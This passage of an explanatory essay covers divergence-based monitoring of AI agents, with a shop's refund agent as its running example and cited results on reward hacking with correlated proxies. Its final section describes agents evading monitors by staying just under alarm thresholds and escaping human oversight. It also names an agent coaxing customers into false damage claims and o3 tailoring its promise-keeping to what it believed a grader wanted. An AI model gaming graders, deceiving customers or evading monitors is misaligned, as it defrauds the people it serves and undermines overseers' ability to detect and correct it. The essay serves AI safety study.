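Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible imitation of the trusted people assigns to it. For the 70-day-old coat, suppose one imitation gives refusal a probability of 0.88, a question 0.07, escalation 0.03 and approval 0.02, and a second gives them 0.80, 0.10, 0.099 and 0.001. The lowest values are 0.80, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.001, which add up to 0.901. With the remaining probability of 0.099, the agent asks a person for help.

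If at least one imitation is accurate, a small divergence from this cautious policy guarantees a small divergence from the trusted people. In theory, requests for help also become rarer over time. But nobody had found a practical way to compute the full method, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend substituting a handful of models where catastrophes are possible. The shop could still use several references and take the lowest probability among them, though this would cause more false alarms. The references should differ in more than their vendor, since separately built systems often make the same mistakes.

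### Small deviations that add up

Even with an accurate reference, actions that differ only slightly from the reference's can lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin controller rewarded for saving money. Each time, it gives slightly less insulin than the base policy would, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

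They therefore compare how often each policy reaches each situation and what it does there. They measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence, χ², and prove that

true gain ≥ (1 / r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

The proxy is the reward the agent trains on, and the true reward measures what people actually want. Gains in both are in standard deviations relative to the base policy, and r is the correlation between the two rewards in the situations the base policy reaches. If r is 0.9, the χ² divergence from the base policy is 0.1 and the proxy hasn't improved, the true result can be at most 0.15 standard deviations worse. The proof assumes that the agent never does anything the base policy would never do, and applying the bound requires knowing r.

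The table shows the true scores in the insulin simulation, where higher is better. Both limits use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and each is shown at its best setting.

| Controller | True score (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained with no limit | −599.0 |
| Trained with a limit on differences in actions | −73.4 |
| Trained with a limit on differences in situations and actions | −48.9 |

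Limiting how much the controller's actions differed from the base policy's prevented disaster but left the controller no better than the base policy. Limiting differences in the situations they encountered instead allowed a large improvement. In the traffic simulation, the two approaches produced much closer results.

The choice of chi-squared also matters, because it gives far more weight than Kullback-Leibler divergence to actions that are very unlikely under the reference. Kullback-Leibler divergence is only about twice as large for the agent that takes a ruinous action 1.6 times in a thousand as for one whose approvals rise from 60% to 65%. Chi-squared is more than 200 times as large. However, chi-squared depends heavily on the reference's smallest probabilities, which are the hardest to estimate.

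Comparing situations would help detect the agent that prompts customers to say their old coats arrived torn, because the share of old coats with a reported tear might rise from 1% to 40%. When there are few situations and actions, the shop can count them, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) does. But the shop would have to compare the counts with past records, because the live reference never handles a ticket itself.

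### Whether an agent would stay close on purpose

All these limits describe the worst case. An agent that has changed by accident will probably spread a divergence of 0.01 over many trivial differences, such as asking slightly more questions. To do as much harm as the limit allows, an agent would have to match the reference in everything except the ruinous action.

A capable agent might do something like this because most objectives are easier to pursue if nobody intervenes. Cohen and colleagues argue that sufficiently capable reinforcement learners would probably recognise an incentive to escape human oversight, if they had actions that made it possible and several other assumptions held. Since alarms bring intervention, such an agent would have a reason to avoid them. Training could also have this effect without the agent planning it. If the shop retrained its agent to cause fewer alarms,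 it would reward any behaviour that kept the score low. There is already evidence that models adjust to what they believe a grader wants. The late version of o3, for example, kept or broke its promises depending on which it believed the grader wanted.

To do much harm at low divergence, however, the agent would need to know about the monitor, predict the reference's probabilities fairly well, and care about what happens after the current ticket. It would also have to give up its new objective on nearly every ticket. Kwa and colleagues point out that policies that exploit a flawed reward at low divergence are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training with an ordinary penalty on divergence will more likely produce another kind. They are less optimistic about training with a fixed cap on divergence, which is more like a monitor's threshold. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues considered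 existing systems too weak to show the full failure they had predicted, but agents have become much more capable since then.

A cap on refunds limits the loss from each payment whether the agent has changed by accident or is avoiding alarms on purpose, so the shop doesn't need to know which before choosing its safeguards. But low average divergence is much better evidence against an accidental change than against a deliberate one.
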